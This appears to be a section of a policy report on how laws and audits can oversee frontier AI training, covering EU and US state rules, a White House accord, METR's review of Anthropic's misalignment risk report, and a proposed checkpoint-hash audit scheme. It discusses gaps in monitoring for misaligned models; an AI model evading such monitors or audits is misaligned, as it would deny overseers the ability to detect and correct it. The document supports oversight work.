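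Since August 2026, the European Commission has also been able to evaluate models itself, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can request technical access to a model, so it could probably ask for checkpoints in a particular case. According to The Next Web (October 2026), some lawyers argue that a research exemption puts a company's tests of unreleased models outside the law's scope. This question is unresolved and matters a great deal for monitoring during training.

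California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. They must also regularly send the state summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The law can cover an unreleased model that employees already use, but it doesn't require tests during training. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to Kaplan, most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less, so this threshold may exclude some of the strongest models.

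New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also requires published frameworks and gives developers only 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. Neither state requires a company to report that a checkpoint can now write exploits if no incident has followed, so an alarm that works as intended would normally stay inside the company.

Six companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. Reuters (December 2026) reports that they agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. Those standards could cover monitoring during training, but none of the published deadlines is specific to it.

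In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed making risk assessments and outside testing mandatory, placing evaluators inside the companies and letting the government block risky training. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, which would give evaluators enough time to test the model thoroughly. Evaluators inside a company could follow a training run as it happened, if the law gave them access to its checkpoints. Congress had passed none of this by early December.

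None of the laws in force specifically requires developers to hand over loss curves, loss slices or a series of checkpoints. Pachocki's proposed common limits would make loss a shared standard, but companies have not adopted them.

### What outsiders can check

METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic's Risk Report shows how much an outside assessment depends on access. The review examined Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment as of July 2026. METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, mainly because the models had limited capabilities and less because of safeguards or alignment training. METR found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

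METR also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of the report, and these led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. If risk is low mainly because a model has limited capabilities, that conclusion no longer holds when a new model becomes more capable, which can happen in the middle of a training run.

Anthropic must obtain an outside review only if a report covers models that cross its automated research threshold and omits information readers need to judge the risk. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request one. The company asks reviewers to comment publicly within 30 days, so they can judge its reasoning and past decisions, but their reviews come too late to influence most training runs.

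Checking whether a company missed or ignored an alarm requires records from the run itself. According to 卜, OpenAI's guidelines call for tamper-proof records of what models do in reinforcement learning, evaluations and internal use, and for enough access for auditors to verify the safety case. A similar arrangement could work for pretraining, with the company sending an auditor a hash of each checkpoint as it is saved, but not the weights. After the run, the auditor would choose a few checkpoints, confirm that their hashes matched, and measure their loss on secret text inside the company's secure systems. A replaced checkpoint would not match its hash, and the company could not have trained the model on the secret text because it had never seen it. The company would have to keep the checkpoints until the audit, under security strict enough for the most dangerous of them.
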